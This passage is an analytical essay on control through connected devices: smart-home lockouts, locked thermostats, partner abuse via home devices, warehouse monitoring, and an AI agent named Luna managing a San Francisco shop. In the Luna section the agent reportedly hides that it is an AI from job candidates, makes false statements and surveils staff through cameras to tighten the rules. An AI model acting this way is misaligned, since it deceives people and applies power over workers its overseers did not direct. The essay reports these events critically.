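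gHacks' *Amazon racist doorbell* quotes Jackson as saying that nobody was home during the delivery and that his camera footage showed no such remark. He explains that his Eufy doorbell had played an automated message, "Excuse me, can I help you?", to a driver who was walking away with headphones on. By the next day Amazon had locked his account and logged out his Echo devices.

This is Jackson's account of the dispute, so the misheard doorbell is less certain than the suspension. Stahie (2023), in *Amazon Suspends Account and Support for a Customer’s IoT Devices*, writes that all of Jackson's Amazon-powered devices became inaccessible. But in the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Smart Home System = Home System That Amazon Can Mess With*, Jackson notes that he ran many services on his own equipment at home. A household that relied on Alexa for everything would have been much worse off that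 week.

The case is troubling even if Amazon had good reason to protect its drivers. A company can stop delivering to an abusive customer without interfering with his lights, but here he used one account for both his deliveries and the devices in his house. The suspension also affected anyone else who lived there and used the same speakers, though nobody had accused them of anything.

Companies can also disable devices without a dispute. Stahie points out that working devices can become useless when their maker closes or ends support, and says this has already happened. The risk is greatest for devices that need a remote server for basic controls, as Eight Sleep's beds did.

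### What a signature can cover

Many customers did not understand the terms they had accepted, which weakens Xcel's best argument, that they consented. When Guidehouse surveyed people who had just joined AC Rewards in 2020, only 10% expected events during the hours given on the website, and more than half expected a change of two or three degrees rather than four. Xcel's website added to the confusion. It gave the hours as 3 p.m. to 7 p.m. when events could run from 2 p.m. to 8 p.m., and it offered email notices that the company did not send. Most of these customers had not knowingly agreed to the programme's ordinary events, let alone to a locked thermostat.

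The way people enrol can weaken their consent further. Guidehouse found that some utilities enrol buyers of new thermostats unless they untick a box. Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their ‘Smart’ Thermostats* (2022) describes an earlier Texas programme that gained control of thermostats through the fine print of a sweepstakes. Techdirt is openly hostile to the utilities, but it is hard to defend treating a sweepstakes entry as a considered decision about home temperature.

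Poor consent is much less serious when customers can override the device, because someone who misunderstood the terms can correct the mistake at the thermostat. Without an override, the company must have explained far more clearly what it might do. A customer who accepts $25 a year to let her home get warm on some afternoons, with the option to stop it, has not obviously agreed to give up that option.

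The other people in the house have agreed to even less. Under Google's agreement for its version of these programmes, only the utility's account holder has to accept the terms, which leaves out about two of the three people in a typical AC Rewards home. Account holders could always set the thermostat to 79°F without asking the others, but they could also turn it down again when a baby or a grandparent began to suffer from the heat. A locked thermostat removes that option, which the account holder had no right to sell on the others' behalf.

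Tenants are in a weaker position than most of Xcel's customers. In Guidehouse's survey, 97% of participants owned the home they lived in, so the households that received the money also put up with the heat. When a landlord installs an electronic lock, the landlord saves money but the tenant has to live with the lock. A tenant who dislikes it may have to turn down the apartment to avoid it, so a signed lease is weak evidence that she wanted the lock.

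## Household members who use the home to control a partner

The person who administers a home's devices often lives there and may be abusing a partner. Coercive control is a pattern of acts by which one person dominates another's daily life. An abuser who can operate the locks, heating, lights and cameras can continue this control from another room or another city. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), published by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that men most often do this to women, though research has concentrated on heterosexual couples.

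### The first reports

*Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, a 2018 New York Times article by Bowles, was one of the earliest collections of cases. It drew on more than 30 interviews with victims, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman who called for help said her air conditioner had switched itself off. Another said the code on her front-door lock changed every day, and a third said she kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Residents of a shelter in San Rafael, California, had told its head about thermostats jumping to 100°F (38°C) and speakers blasting music.

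A doctor in Silicon Valley told a newspaper that her husband, an engineer, controlled the thermostat, the lights and the music. She did not know how all of it worked or exactly how to remove him from the accounts. She was planning to leave and meant to pull the thermostat out of the wall.

The victims who spoke to the paper were all women, many of them from wealthy areas where people had bought these devices early. None let the paper print her name, so outsiders can't check the accounts, but domestic violence workers and lawyers who had handled the cases corroborated them. Bowles found nobody counting cases, so the article couldn't show how common such abuse was. Several police officials said the technology was too new to have come up in their cases.

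### From installing the devices to controlling a partner

The control usually starts when one partner sets up the devices and keeps the administrator's account. In many of the cases reported to Refuge (2024), a British domestic abuse charity, victims were at risk because they had no access to that account.

Men may be more likely to control a home's smart devices. A researcher at Intel told Bowles that men install most connected home gadgets. For *Can Prosuming Become Perilous?*, Sovacool, Furszyfer-Del Rio and Martiskainen (2021) surveyed 1,032 British householders and found that 60.5% of men said they had a good or very good idea of what smart systems are, compared with 49.2% of women. They infer from this that women could be more vulnerable to abuse.

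That inference is plausible but weak. People rated their own knowledge, and men may have rated theirs more generously. The survey also compared men and women in general, not the two partners in a couple. The researchers held three focus groups, with 18 people in all, but decided that abuse was too sensitive to ask about directly there or in the survey, so the study did not measure how many people have experienced it.

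For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023), Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues interviewed three victims and 17 advocates (people who support victims through a charity or legal service) in the United States, and recorded 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. Some couples had bought a camera together to watch a child or a pet, and one partner later used it to watch the other.

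An abuser can also hide how much access he has. One victim's partner claimed he could not see the Ring video doorbell on his phone. The victim later found his phone on the list of authorised devices in the settings. The doorbell kept a record of who had watched the live video, but he could have deleted an entry before the victim came home.

Devices other than cameras can also reveal a person's movements. A garage-door opener or an alarm system logs when someone leaves and returns. One abuser used a smart speaker to find out when his victim would be at the grocery store, then confronted her there. Another victim, who lived with cameras, a connected garage door and an alarm, said it felt like being in jail. A log can have much the same effect as a locked door on someone who expects to be questioned about every trip.

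Other abusers use the same access to change the home itself. In one case, flickering lights kept the victim awake and swings in temperature raised the energy bill. One abuser cut his victim off from the internet by changing the Wi-Fi password, and another locked the victim out by changing the code on a smart lock the couple had shared.

Spying came up much more often than lockouts. Of the 20 people interviewed, 14 described hidden location trackers and 13 hidden cameras, while only two described abusers who restricted access to devices or to the house. Sovacool and colleagues repeat another organisation's warning that abusers could use smart locks to lock victims in as well as out, but they give no case. An ordinary thumb turn on the inside of the door would usually let a victim out, although it can't protect someone who is afraid to leave.

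### After the abuser moves out

An abuser who moves out and returns the keys may still have the account that controls the home's devices. Four of the people Stephenson and colleagues interviewed described abusers who had left a shared home but could still watch it through its cameras or doorbell. Some of the abusers in the study had left because of a restraining order.

One victim stayed in the house with the children after the partner left, and tried to take over the devices. The victim's Amazon account was connected to all of them, but the doorbell was registered to the partner's account with Ring, which Amazon owns. Amazon said it could not unlink the doorbell without his password, so the victim needed his help to stop him watching the front door. The couple were divorcing, and a court would have to decide who owned the smart bulbs.

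### Why victims doubt themselves

A sudden change in heating or lighting often has an innocent cause. The office study *Genie* found thermostats whose set points changed in the middle of the night. An overnight update to a smart lock can also change how soon it locks. An abuser can therefore blame the software, and his partner may believe him. *When convenience becomes control* (Johnstone, 2025) describes University of Bath research on online forums and the views of support services. Johnstone writes that people can put unexpected changes down to glitches or coincidence and begin to doubt their own observations.

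A victim may be unable to prove who is controlling a device. An advocate told Stephenson and colleagues about a woman whose partner was harassing her through a thermostat. The woman had no proof that it was him, though the advocate asked, "But who else has that control?" Most of the devices in these cases kept no record showing the victim which account had changed a setting.

The timing of the changes can be better evidence of abuse than any single change. A fault might turn the heating off at any hour, but it is unlikely to do so only after arguments, or only when one person is home alone. Such a pattern may take weeks to notice, and a victim may ask for help before she can show one. Brodie, who leads training for Refuge's specialist team, writes in *Lessons from the Frontline* that survivors often describe feeling "paranoid" or "uneasy" at home without being able to say how the abuser is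 causing this. Professionals who dismiss them can leave them more isolated.

### What the figures count

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many people suffer abuse from a partner through home devices. The available figures measure something broader or different.

Refuge recorded 967 referrals to its Technology-Facilitated Abuse and Economic Empowerment team between April 2025 and March 2026, up 78% from 542 the year before. Of the survivors referred, 414 (43%) reported economic abuse, which can include debts from car finance, with or without abuse through technology. Even if the other 553 referrals all concerned technology alone, they would include abuse through phones, social media and location tracking, not just smart home devices. The count also excludes victims who never reach the team.

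The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns* reports 829 referrals to the same team in calendar 2025, up 62% from 512 in 2024. Calendar 2025 shares nine months with the period covered by the first figure, so this is mostly the same growth measured over different dates. Together, the two figures imply 138 more referrals in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, which suggests that the growth continued.

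In WAVE's *Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, a specialist team reports a 62% rise in referrals but says that survivors and professionals are getting better at recognising this kind of abuse, so the rise does not necessarily mean that abuse has increased. Brodie writes that reports of hidden surveillance and smart-device misuse are still growing, but gives no figures.

An older count relates more directly to devices in the home. Elks reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that, by late August of one year, Refuge had seen nearly 1,000 cases involving devices such as home hubs, smart TVs and fitness trackers. That is more than the specialist team's referrals for the whole of 2024/25, but it doesn't show that abuse fell, because Refuge may have been counting cases across all its services. The count also includes fitness trackers, which aren't part of the building.

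*Top IoT Devices Reported By Abuse Victims* (2021), by Avast, a security software company that worked with Refuge, lists the ten connected devices that victims reported most often. They include thermostats, smart locks, doorbells, speakers and cameras. The list can show which devices to check, but it doesn't give the number of cases for any of them, so it can't show how likely each is to be involved.

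Survey figures for Australia are much higher because they cover far more behaviour. eSafety cites a survey by Powell and Flynn of more than 4,500 adults, in which 51% had ever experienced technology-facilitated abuse. Of those, 37% said it had happened in a relationship with a current or former partner, which works out to about 19% of all adults surveyed. The abuse may have been threatening messages or intimate images shared without consent, with no smart home device involved.

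The nearest estimate for home devices alone comes from *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices*, by Moh, Datta and colleagues, who surveyed 483 American adults in July 2022 about the previous five years. They report that 43% had experienced someone using one of their home devices without explicit permission, although their count of 224 people works out to 46%. At least 19% described an incident that had made them uncomfortable or upset, which the researchers classed as misuse.

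This 19% matches the Australian figure only by coincidence. It covers misuse by anyone, including a friend who changes the television settings or an aunt who accidentally orders something through a speaker. A few incidents were much more serious. One person's partner got the login for a Ring doorbell and used it to watch them come and go. The person found out only when the partner spoke through the doorbell.

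The survey also has an important gap. Moh and colleagues asked people about misuse of their own devices, so a woman whose husband owned the thermostat and used it against her would have had no obvious place to report it. The sample was also small for studying this abuse. If one adult in 100 had suffered it, a survey of 483 would be expected to reach about five of them. The researchers say that they probably missed rare and very severe cases.

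### An attacker with the right password

Much research on smart-home security has looked for ways a skilled stranger could break in. Moh and colleagues, for example, mention researchers who sent commands to a smart speaker by pointing a laser through a window. Better passwords and encryption help against many strangers, but an abusive partner already has the password. A stronger password can even help him, since it may lock out the person he is abusing.

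In *SoK* (2021), He, Zhao and colleagues tried to correct this emphasis. They reviewed about a decade of research on sensors that might help control who may do what in a home, and analysed 94 pairings of a sensor with a situation it could detect. They argued that relatives, roommates, guests and workers often have stronger motives than distant strangers and need little skill. For example, a child can take a sleeping parent's phone, or someone can play a recording of an authorised voice to a smart speaker.

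Suppose a household has agreed that the bedroom camera may record only when nobody is home. Someone who wants to spy can cover the motion sensor with paper. The system then detects no movement, treats the house as empty and starts the camera. He et al. name partner violence as one setting in which a person might try to get round such a rule.

They still assume in their model that a reasonable person wrote the rule. They explicitly leave out domestic abusers who set unreasonable rules, and say that protecting people from such abusers takes more than access control. An access check only verifies that an account has permission. An administrator who turns off the heating at 3 a.m. has permission, so the system correctly carries out the command even though it leaves the person in bed cold.

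Other researchers have focused on this attacker. Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding (2020) argue in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* that smart devices can unintentionally give their owners "ultimate power" over partners in the same household. In *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson and colleagues used web pages found through Google to identify 32 devices that abusers had used for spying or harassment. They sorted the abuse into four patterns, including "Intended Use", which a software patch would do little to stop because the device is working as its maker meant it to.

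### Why victims can't simply unplug the device

Unplugging a camera stops it recording, but the abuser may notice within minutes that the picture has gone. A lawyer told Bowles that a disabled device could "trigger enhanced violence". About half the people whom Stephenson and colleagues interviewed raised the same problem. An abuser may get an email about a changed setting, lose the feed from a hidden camera or, if he still lives there, see that a device has moved. One victim removed a tracker from her car with help from the police and found a new one days later. She found about ten in all over several months.

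These warnings come from people who work with victims, and nobody has measured how often removing a device leads to violence. Caution still makes sense, because a victim may lose some privacy by waiting a few days, but a badly timed change could put her in physical danger. For some victims, it is safer in the short term to leave the camera running and be careful about what they say near it.

Removing a device can also destroy evidence. A factory reset may erase its history, and throwing a camera away prevents anyone from examining it. This matters because many victims already have little proof. One who had tried to get help said that officials took no interest unless there was bleeding or visible bruising.

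Victims who turn everything off may also lose devices they rely on to call a friend or see who is at the door. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Bowles that victims who can't work out how the abuser is getting into their devices sometimes switch everything off, which isolates them further. Another victim considered removing the smart lights her abuser was misusing, but she needed some light to feel comfortable and sleep.

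### What support services advise

Johnstone recommends making a safety plan before changing passwords or removing anything. A victim can list the devices and who has access to each, and keep a record of unusual activity if that is safe. She should research on a device the abuser can't reach, such as a friend's phone or a library computer, because he may be able to see the searches and messages on her own devices. eSafety suggests planning with a support worker, since an abuser may become more dangerous if he discovers that the victim is seeking help.

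Small changes can sometimes reduce the surveillance without revealing that the victim has found it. One advocate advised a client who had found an AirTag, a small Bluetooth tracker, to keep it but stop carrying it. The abuser then learned less about her movements, and she kept the evidence. Another victim turned off the alarm system's notifications when leaving home, which made the escape harder for the partner to notice.

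Once a victim has left, or the abuser has moved out, the aim is usually to remove all of the abuser's access, which takes more than one new password. eSafety warns that shared logins, family accounts and secondary profiles can each leave someone else in control. *When convenience becomes control*, by the British support service SARSAS, adds children's devices and accounts to the list, since abusers sometimes use them to watch the other parent. A friend who changed one victim's Wi-Fi password needed a couple of hours to reconnect all the devices.

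Refuge offers an online Home Tech Tool that helps survivors identify devices an abuser could misuse and secure them safely. The team quoted by WAVE tries to help people use technology safely rather than telling them to go offline or delete their social media. This avoids punishing the victim for the abuser's behaviour, but it requires someone who understands the devices and the danger the victim faces.

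Experts in this kind of abuse are scarce. All the advocates in the study by Stephenson and colleagues lacked expertise in it or in technology generally, and one said that she could sometimes only repeat what she had read on Google. Advocates often had only one phone call to help a client, and many never heard whether the client had followed their advice or what the abuser did next.

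## Workplaces where software directs, measures and penalises staff

A woman who expects her partner to question her about every trip may stay at home even though the front door is unlocked. An employer can create similar pressure with much more detailed records. Software can time each task a worker does, and the worker's income may depend on the result. Using software to assign work or to monitor, evaluate or discipline workers is called algorithmic management.

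### How the loop works

The software regulates a worker's pace much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. In a warehouse, for example, it sends a task to a worker's handheld scanner. Each scan records what she handled and when, and scanning a shelf's barcode also records where she is. The software turns these records into a score, such as items per hour, and compares it with a target. She may get a warning or a visit from a supervisor if she misses the target, or a bonus if she beats it. The employer or the software then adjusts the target, and the process repeats.

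The last step can make the work harder even if nobody decides that it should. Suppose one worker stores 80 items an hour and another stores 120, and the software sets each month's target at the previous month's average. The first target is 100. If the slower worker speeds up to meet it, the average rises to 110 and she is behind again. Each time she catches up, the target rises further towards the faster worker's 120.

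Unlike a boiler, a worker who knows the target can change her behaviour before the software acts. The loop can therefore confine people without a locked door, because a worker who is free to walk to the toilet still has to consider how the walk will affect her score.

How much faster a worker must work to make up for a toilet visit depends on scoring details that she may never see. Suppose her target is 100 items an hour and the visit takes 12 minutes. If the software scores her over an eight-hour shift, she can make up the time by working about 3% faster for the rest of the day. If it scores each hour separately, she has to work 25% faster for the other 48 minutes.

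A fixed limit on inactivity is stricter for staff who work far from the toilet. If the software flags any gap of more than ten minutes, a worker four minutes' walk away has two minutes to use the toilet, while a colleague who works next to it has most of the ten. The software can also count useful work as inactivity. Someone who stops to clear a blocked aisle or help a new colleague isn't scanning anything, so the scanner records the same gap as it would if she were resting.

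### Amazon's scanners in France

Amazon's French warehouses are an unusually well-documented example, because France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and then a court examined the software's indicators one by one. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that Amazon gave each warehouse worker a scanner and used the data to move people between tasks in real time, plan the work, decide who needed training and assess each employee every week.

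Amazon declared 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions. The scanners captured less of some jobs, including moving bins and training new employees.

The CNIL inspected Amazon's offices and two warehouses in November 2019, after press articles about conditions there. In December 2023 it fined the company €32 million. It accepted that Amazon's business could justify using scanners, but ruled that three of the indicators were illegal and that the company kept too much data. Amazon appealed (Reuters, *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*, 2024). On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators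 were lawful.

The "Stow Machine Gun" indicator signalled an error when someone storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon said it needed this to make sure workers checked items for damage, Silicon UK reports. Scanning an item every 1.25 seconds would add up to 2,880 an hour, so the indicator detected sudden bursts and did not set a working pace. The CNIL objected that the indicator let Amazon monitor storage work to the nearest second. According to PPC Land, however, the court found that it identified handling errors and did not constrain how fast people worked.

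The "idle time" indicator recorded gaps of ten minutes or more. The CNIL was concerned that an employee might have to justify any interruption, however short. The court considered the indicator proportionate because it did not record shorter pauses or govern legally required breaks.

The CNIL and the court seem to have understood the third indicator, for "latency", differently. The CNIL said it recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes, whereas the court said it covered scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks. The software could record a four-minute toilet visit at any time of day under the CNIL's description, but under the court's it would mainly catch people who stretched their breaks, which is much easier to defend.

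The court still upheld the finding that Amazon had kept its indicators for too long, and reduced the fine to €15 million. Amazon had stored every worker's data for 31 days without showing why it needed to. Someone who works five days a week does about 22 shifts in that time. If she goes over the ten-minute limit once per shift, her supervisor can look up 22 incidents and ask about each. The CNIL thought real-time data and weekly summaries would be enough to help, train and assess staff.

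Amazon did not contest some of the other findings. Until April 2020 it did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before the scanners began collecting their data. Several people also shared one account for the video surveillance software, which made it harder to trace who had viewed the footage. Shared logins cause a similar problem for victims of abuse through home devices.

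The court was right that a ten-minute limit spares most short pauses. But a worker going to the toilet doesn't know whether there will be a queue, so she has to think about the limit even on visits that take six minutes. The software's record of flagged workers doesn't include the times she decided not to go.

Amazon itself undermined the case for such a tight limit. After the fine, it said it would turn off the speed indicator and raise the threshold for idle-time alerts from ten minutes to 30, according to Silicon UK. It presumably expected its warehouses to keep running after these changes, and almost no toilet visit would trigger an alert at 30 minutes. Under the court's reasoning, though, the law required neither change.

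### A smile to open the door

Canon's office in Beijing controlled staff more directly than the warehouse software, which left people free to move and recorded the results. Staff had to smile at cameras with smile recognition to get in or book a meeting room. Canon said it wanted to encourage a positive atmosphere. The system attracted wide press attention in 2021.

This is conditional access in its simplest form. The camera checks for a smile and the door opens only if it detects one, so no supervisor has to read a report and decide whether to act. The camera can detect the shape of a mouth but not cheerfulness. A rule that seems trivial because it is easy to satisfy therefore still makes an employee whose father has just died fake a smile to get to her desk. Canon may have sincerely wanted a happier office, but a system like this mostly gets employees to smile at the door, whether or not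 they are happy. European Union law now restricts emotion recognition at work.

### An agent opens a shop

In the warehouses, people chose the indicators and decided what to do about the results. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, software also wrote the staff rules and chose the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on the shop. The startup gave a language-model agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit.

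Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the credit card. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that Luna and the staff communicate through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Luna can use it to assign tasks, ask for photographs of the shop or change the schedule. During job interviews, Luna did not always tell candidates that it was an AI. When one candidate remarked that its camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face.

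Most accounts name Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna, but TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder names Claude Opus 4.8. If Andon Labs changed the model, Luna's conduct in April may be a poor guide to its conduct in August.

It is also unclear how much Luna does alone. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, mostly without human input. It says harder problems, such as broken tools, go to "the Board". The post was a reply to a request for logs showing which decisions were Luna's and which were people's, but a language model's description of its own work can't settle that question.

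### Cameras and schedules

Luna can view still images from a security camera in the shop. When the images showed an employee using a phone during a slow hour, Luna rewrote the employee handbook to make the phone rules stricter, according to Claw Times, a minor site relaying a report by NBC News. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that when the team saw this, "we thought, wow, it feels dystopian."

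The episode shows most of the management loop. The camera took a measurement, the agent judged it against its standard for good work, and all staff got a stricter rule. A human manager in the shop might have noticed that there were no customers to serve and taken no action.

*AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, raises privacy concerns about the surveillance. It also reports that Luna made false statements about the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry's text is AI-generated, so it only weakly supports these claims.

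Luna got the shop ready for its opening but failed to schedule staff, according to SFist (2026). Claw Times, citing Business Insider, dates the failure to the day after the grand opening, when Luna had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. bzh.life reports that Luna also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend and changed the schedule after discussing it with the team.

Mistakes like these can spoil a worker's day off or cost her a day's wages. Staff at Andon Market have some protection against losing wages, because people at Andon Labs arrange the pay if Luna cancels a shift.

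The workers have that protection because they are formally employees of Andon Labs, not Luna, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections (Fortune, 2026). The company said no one's livelihood depended on "an AI's judgment alone", but added, "For now." Reports differ on how many people this covered. Fortune mentions two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had hired three people before the dismissal, one of them part-time.

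### Seventeen late shifts

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those late shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

Under Luna's own handbook, as TechFeed summarises it, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness after that would lead to dismissal. But Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

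The missing records matter because a formal warning depends on the number of unexcused late arrivals. According to Pirate Wires, the shop opened on 1 April, about four and a half months before the announcement, so at least four of the 17 late arrivals must have fallen within a single 30-day period, however they were spread out. If those were unexcused, the employee must have reached the threshold for a formal warning. The six that Luna recorded could have been too far apart to reach it, so a reviewer who relied on Luna's records might have concluded that a warning was not justified.

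Andon Labs says the handbook "disappeared from Luna's memory" (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). A language model can use only what it learned in training and the text it is currently given. An agent that works for months therefore has to save its rules somewhere and look them up at the right time. If it doesn't look them up, they have no effect, even though the employee may still have a copy of the handbook and believe it applies.

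Stan reports that Luna issued increasingly strong warnings about the employee's lateness and arranged extra training, but for months took no step that affected the employee's contract.

Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee said they were going to a store when nobody else was there to watch the shop. Luna replied "STOP", but had no way to enforce the instruction.

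### Who dismissed the worker?

People at Andon Labs took part in the firing described in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), although the headline attributes it to Claude alone. They first asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then to assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

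Barmann writes that Luna went through the process of firing the employee and telling them. Stan, TechFeed and Pirate Wires report that humans carried out the dismissal, and Pirate Wires adds that Luna thought a conversation would be best. The accounts would be consistent if Luna planned the steps and a person spoke to the employee.

The company has been open about its part. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes it calling the dismissal a single event in which "we had to remind her to act". The company also said it had been unsure whether current models would make such a decision at all. The case is reasonable evidence on that narrower point, because Luna recommended dismissal when someone reminded Luna of the rule and asked about an employee who had broken it many times.

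It is much weaker evidence that an agent would dismiss someone on its own. Asking whether a worker is still a good fit, right after citing a rule that ends in dismissal, strongly suggests an answer, and Luna had gone months without reaching that answer unprompted.

The human review was also less independent than it sounds, because the company that checked the recommendation had asked for the assessment and so presumably already thought there was a problem. A reviewer new to the case might ask whether months of tolerated lateness had led the employee to think the rule no longer applied. The company may have asked this too, and 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts would be hard to excuse in most shops. But human review gives an employee little assurance unless the reviewer is willing to reject the recommendation.

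Guaranteed pay and legal protections ensured that a company with legal duties, rather than a program, was answerable for the decision to dismiss the employee. They were not meant to save the employee's job, and they did not. Some laws also restrict dismissals made by software alone, but a company can often avoid these restrictions by having a person approve the result.

Luna then quickly recommended a replacement. Andon Labs thought this was too quick, Barmann reports, because the candidate may have been under-qualified and had missed the first scheduled interview. The choice was odd, since Luna had just recommended dismissing someone for unreliability.

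A second AI-generated entry in the OECD's database, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), links the dismissal and Luna's other decisions to significant financial losses. The dismissal probably caused little of this, since the shop's first results already showed a loss of about $13,000, according to bzh.life. Luna had estimated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even.

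### Do staff get a fairer boss?

Employers and software makers have some good arguments for algorithmic management. A program can apply the same rule to everyone without favouritism, and it may detect a dangerous mistake that a busy supervisor would miss. Many workers have had managers who were less fair or less attentive than this.

Luna applied its written rule inconsistently, recording only about a third of the employee's 17 late arrivals. This leniency helped the employee for a while, but colleagues who arrived on time had to work with someone who often didn't, and the employee could not tell which late arrival would count. A simple program that compared clock-in times with the schedule would have caught all 17. It would also have counted a late arrival on a morning when the trains stopped, unless someone had the authority to correct the record.

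The same rule can also affect some workers more than others. The ten-minute limit in the French warehouses applied to everyone who did the monitored tasks, but it would be much harder on a pregnant worker or someone with a bowel condition. A supervisor who quietly allows such a worker more time is showing a kind of favouritism, but is right to do so. Removing supervisors' discretion prevents this kindness as well as unfair favours.

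An AI manager may favour some staff over others, or at least produce the same results. Barmann links to an April SFist story with a headline about Luna "Paying Female Employees Less". TechFeed reports that Luna negotiated pay, so the gap may have arisen because some candidates asked for more and got it. With so few employees, it could also come from one person's experience or hours. Still, the reported gap is a reason to doubt that software will make pay fairer without further checks.

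The safety argument for monitoring is harder to judge. Amazon said its monitoring was necessary for security, quality and efficiency, and checking goods for damage is a sensible aim. But workers' own safety depends more on how fast they have to work. In 2024, a US Senate committee investigating injuries in Amazon's American warehouses concluded that the company's demand for speed was putting workers at risk. Amazon rejected that conclusion.

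Even if the committee was right about speed, a foreman with a stopwatch can also push people too hard. Software can track everyone for the whole shift, which a foreman cannot do. To separate the effects of speed and tracking, researchers would need to compare injuries in warehouses with the same targets but different amounts of tracking.

The evidence on stress is mostly indirect. The CNIL found that Amazon's scanners put employees under "continuous pressure", and took into account that the constraints on them contributed directly to the company's profits. It based its judgement on inspections and complaints and did not measure anyone's health. The Council of State took a milder view of the same indicators.

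Staff at Andon Market disagree about working for Luna. One who had been there from the start told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He wasn't upset by his colleague's dismissal and worried more about Luna's failure to make money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". A boss can be easy to work for and still feel degrading, and the shop is too small to show which reaction would be more common.

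His freedom also depended partly on Luna doing its job badly. An agent that remembered its handbook and checked every camera image could use the same tools to supervise him much more closely. According to Stan, Petersson said that the experiment did not show that an AI boss is more ruthless than a human one, and that a human would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. But Barmann also quotes him telling Inc. that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live with the result.

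## Confinement for protection in care and quarantine

Nursing homes for people with dementia are often more open than employers about restricting movement, because a resident who leaves alone may get lost or step into traffic. *The use of global positional satellite location in dementia* reports that roughly four in ten people with dementia get lost outdoors at some point, and nearly one in ten do so repeatedly. It adds that many don't go far and can find their own way back, so a locked door also confines people who would have come to little harm.

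### What stops a resident and what only calls staff

A keypad on a door or lift stops anyone who can't enter the code from leaving. Fire codes have special rules for locked care units. A door alarm lets the resident through and alerts staff. When software detects an electronic tag, worn in a bracelet or sewn into clothing, near an exit, it can sound an alarm or lock the door. Sturge, Janus and colleagues (2023), in *The Moral and Gender Implications of Measures Used to Modulate the Mobility*, reviewed 30 studies of dementia care and found tags used for both purposes. Tags that control doors can give each resident a different range, so a door that opens for one resident may stay shut for another.

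A GPS tracker reports where a resident is but can't stop her, and staff decide whether to bring her back. A bed or chair sensor is usually a pad that detects when a patient's weight lifts off it, then sounds an alarm or pages a nurse. Some newer systems use cameras. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* describes a ceiling unit that sends out near-infrared light, measures the distance to whatever reflects it and analyses the person's posture, even in the dark.

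Detecting a fall is easier than predicting one. Suppose a ward has ten falls per 1,000 patient-days, and software predicts each morning who will fall that day. If it predicts eight of the ten falls but also flags a tenth of the other 990 patient-days, only 8 of its 107 warnings, about 7%, will be correct. If staff kept every flagged patient in bed, they would mostly restrict people who weren't going to fall that day.

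Sturge and colleagues report that some residents also get around the equipment by following a visitor through the door, swapping tags or entering a code that staff have posted beside the exit. A posted code confines only the people too impaired to use it. Staff also turn off alarms that go off too often.

### Do bed alarms prevent falls?

Hospitals could probably use far fewer bed and chair alarms. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on 18 wards in Melbourne. The wards started with their usual alarms, then switched in pairs, in randomly chosen months, to fewer or none. Hospital representatives had agreed beforehand that the alarms needed to prevent at least two falls per 1,000 bed days to justify their costs and side effects.

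On wards that cut back on alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper confidence limit was just under two, which barely met the standard. On wards that aimed to use no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out a rise that would matter. Those wards still had alarms in use in 16 of 45 monthly records, which makes the comparison less clear. The trial found no significant difference in injuries.

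The most likely reason for such a small effect is that help comes too late. Earlier research cited by Pu and colleagues found that 52% of alarms were false, and that nurses who weren't already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond. An unsteady patient can fall within seconds of standing up. Alarms account for an estimated 11% of what Australian hospitals spend on preventing falls, including staff time. Patients on the wards that aimed to use no alarms reported less disturbance from alarms at night, but they didn't rate their sleep as better overall.

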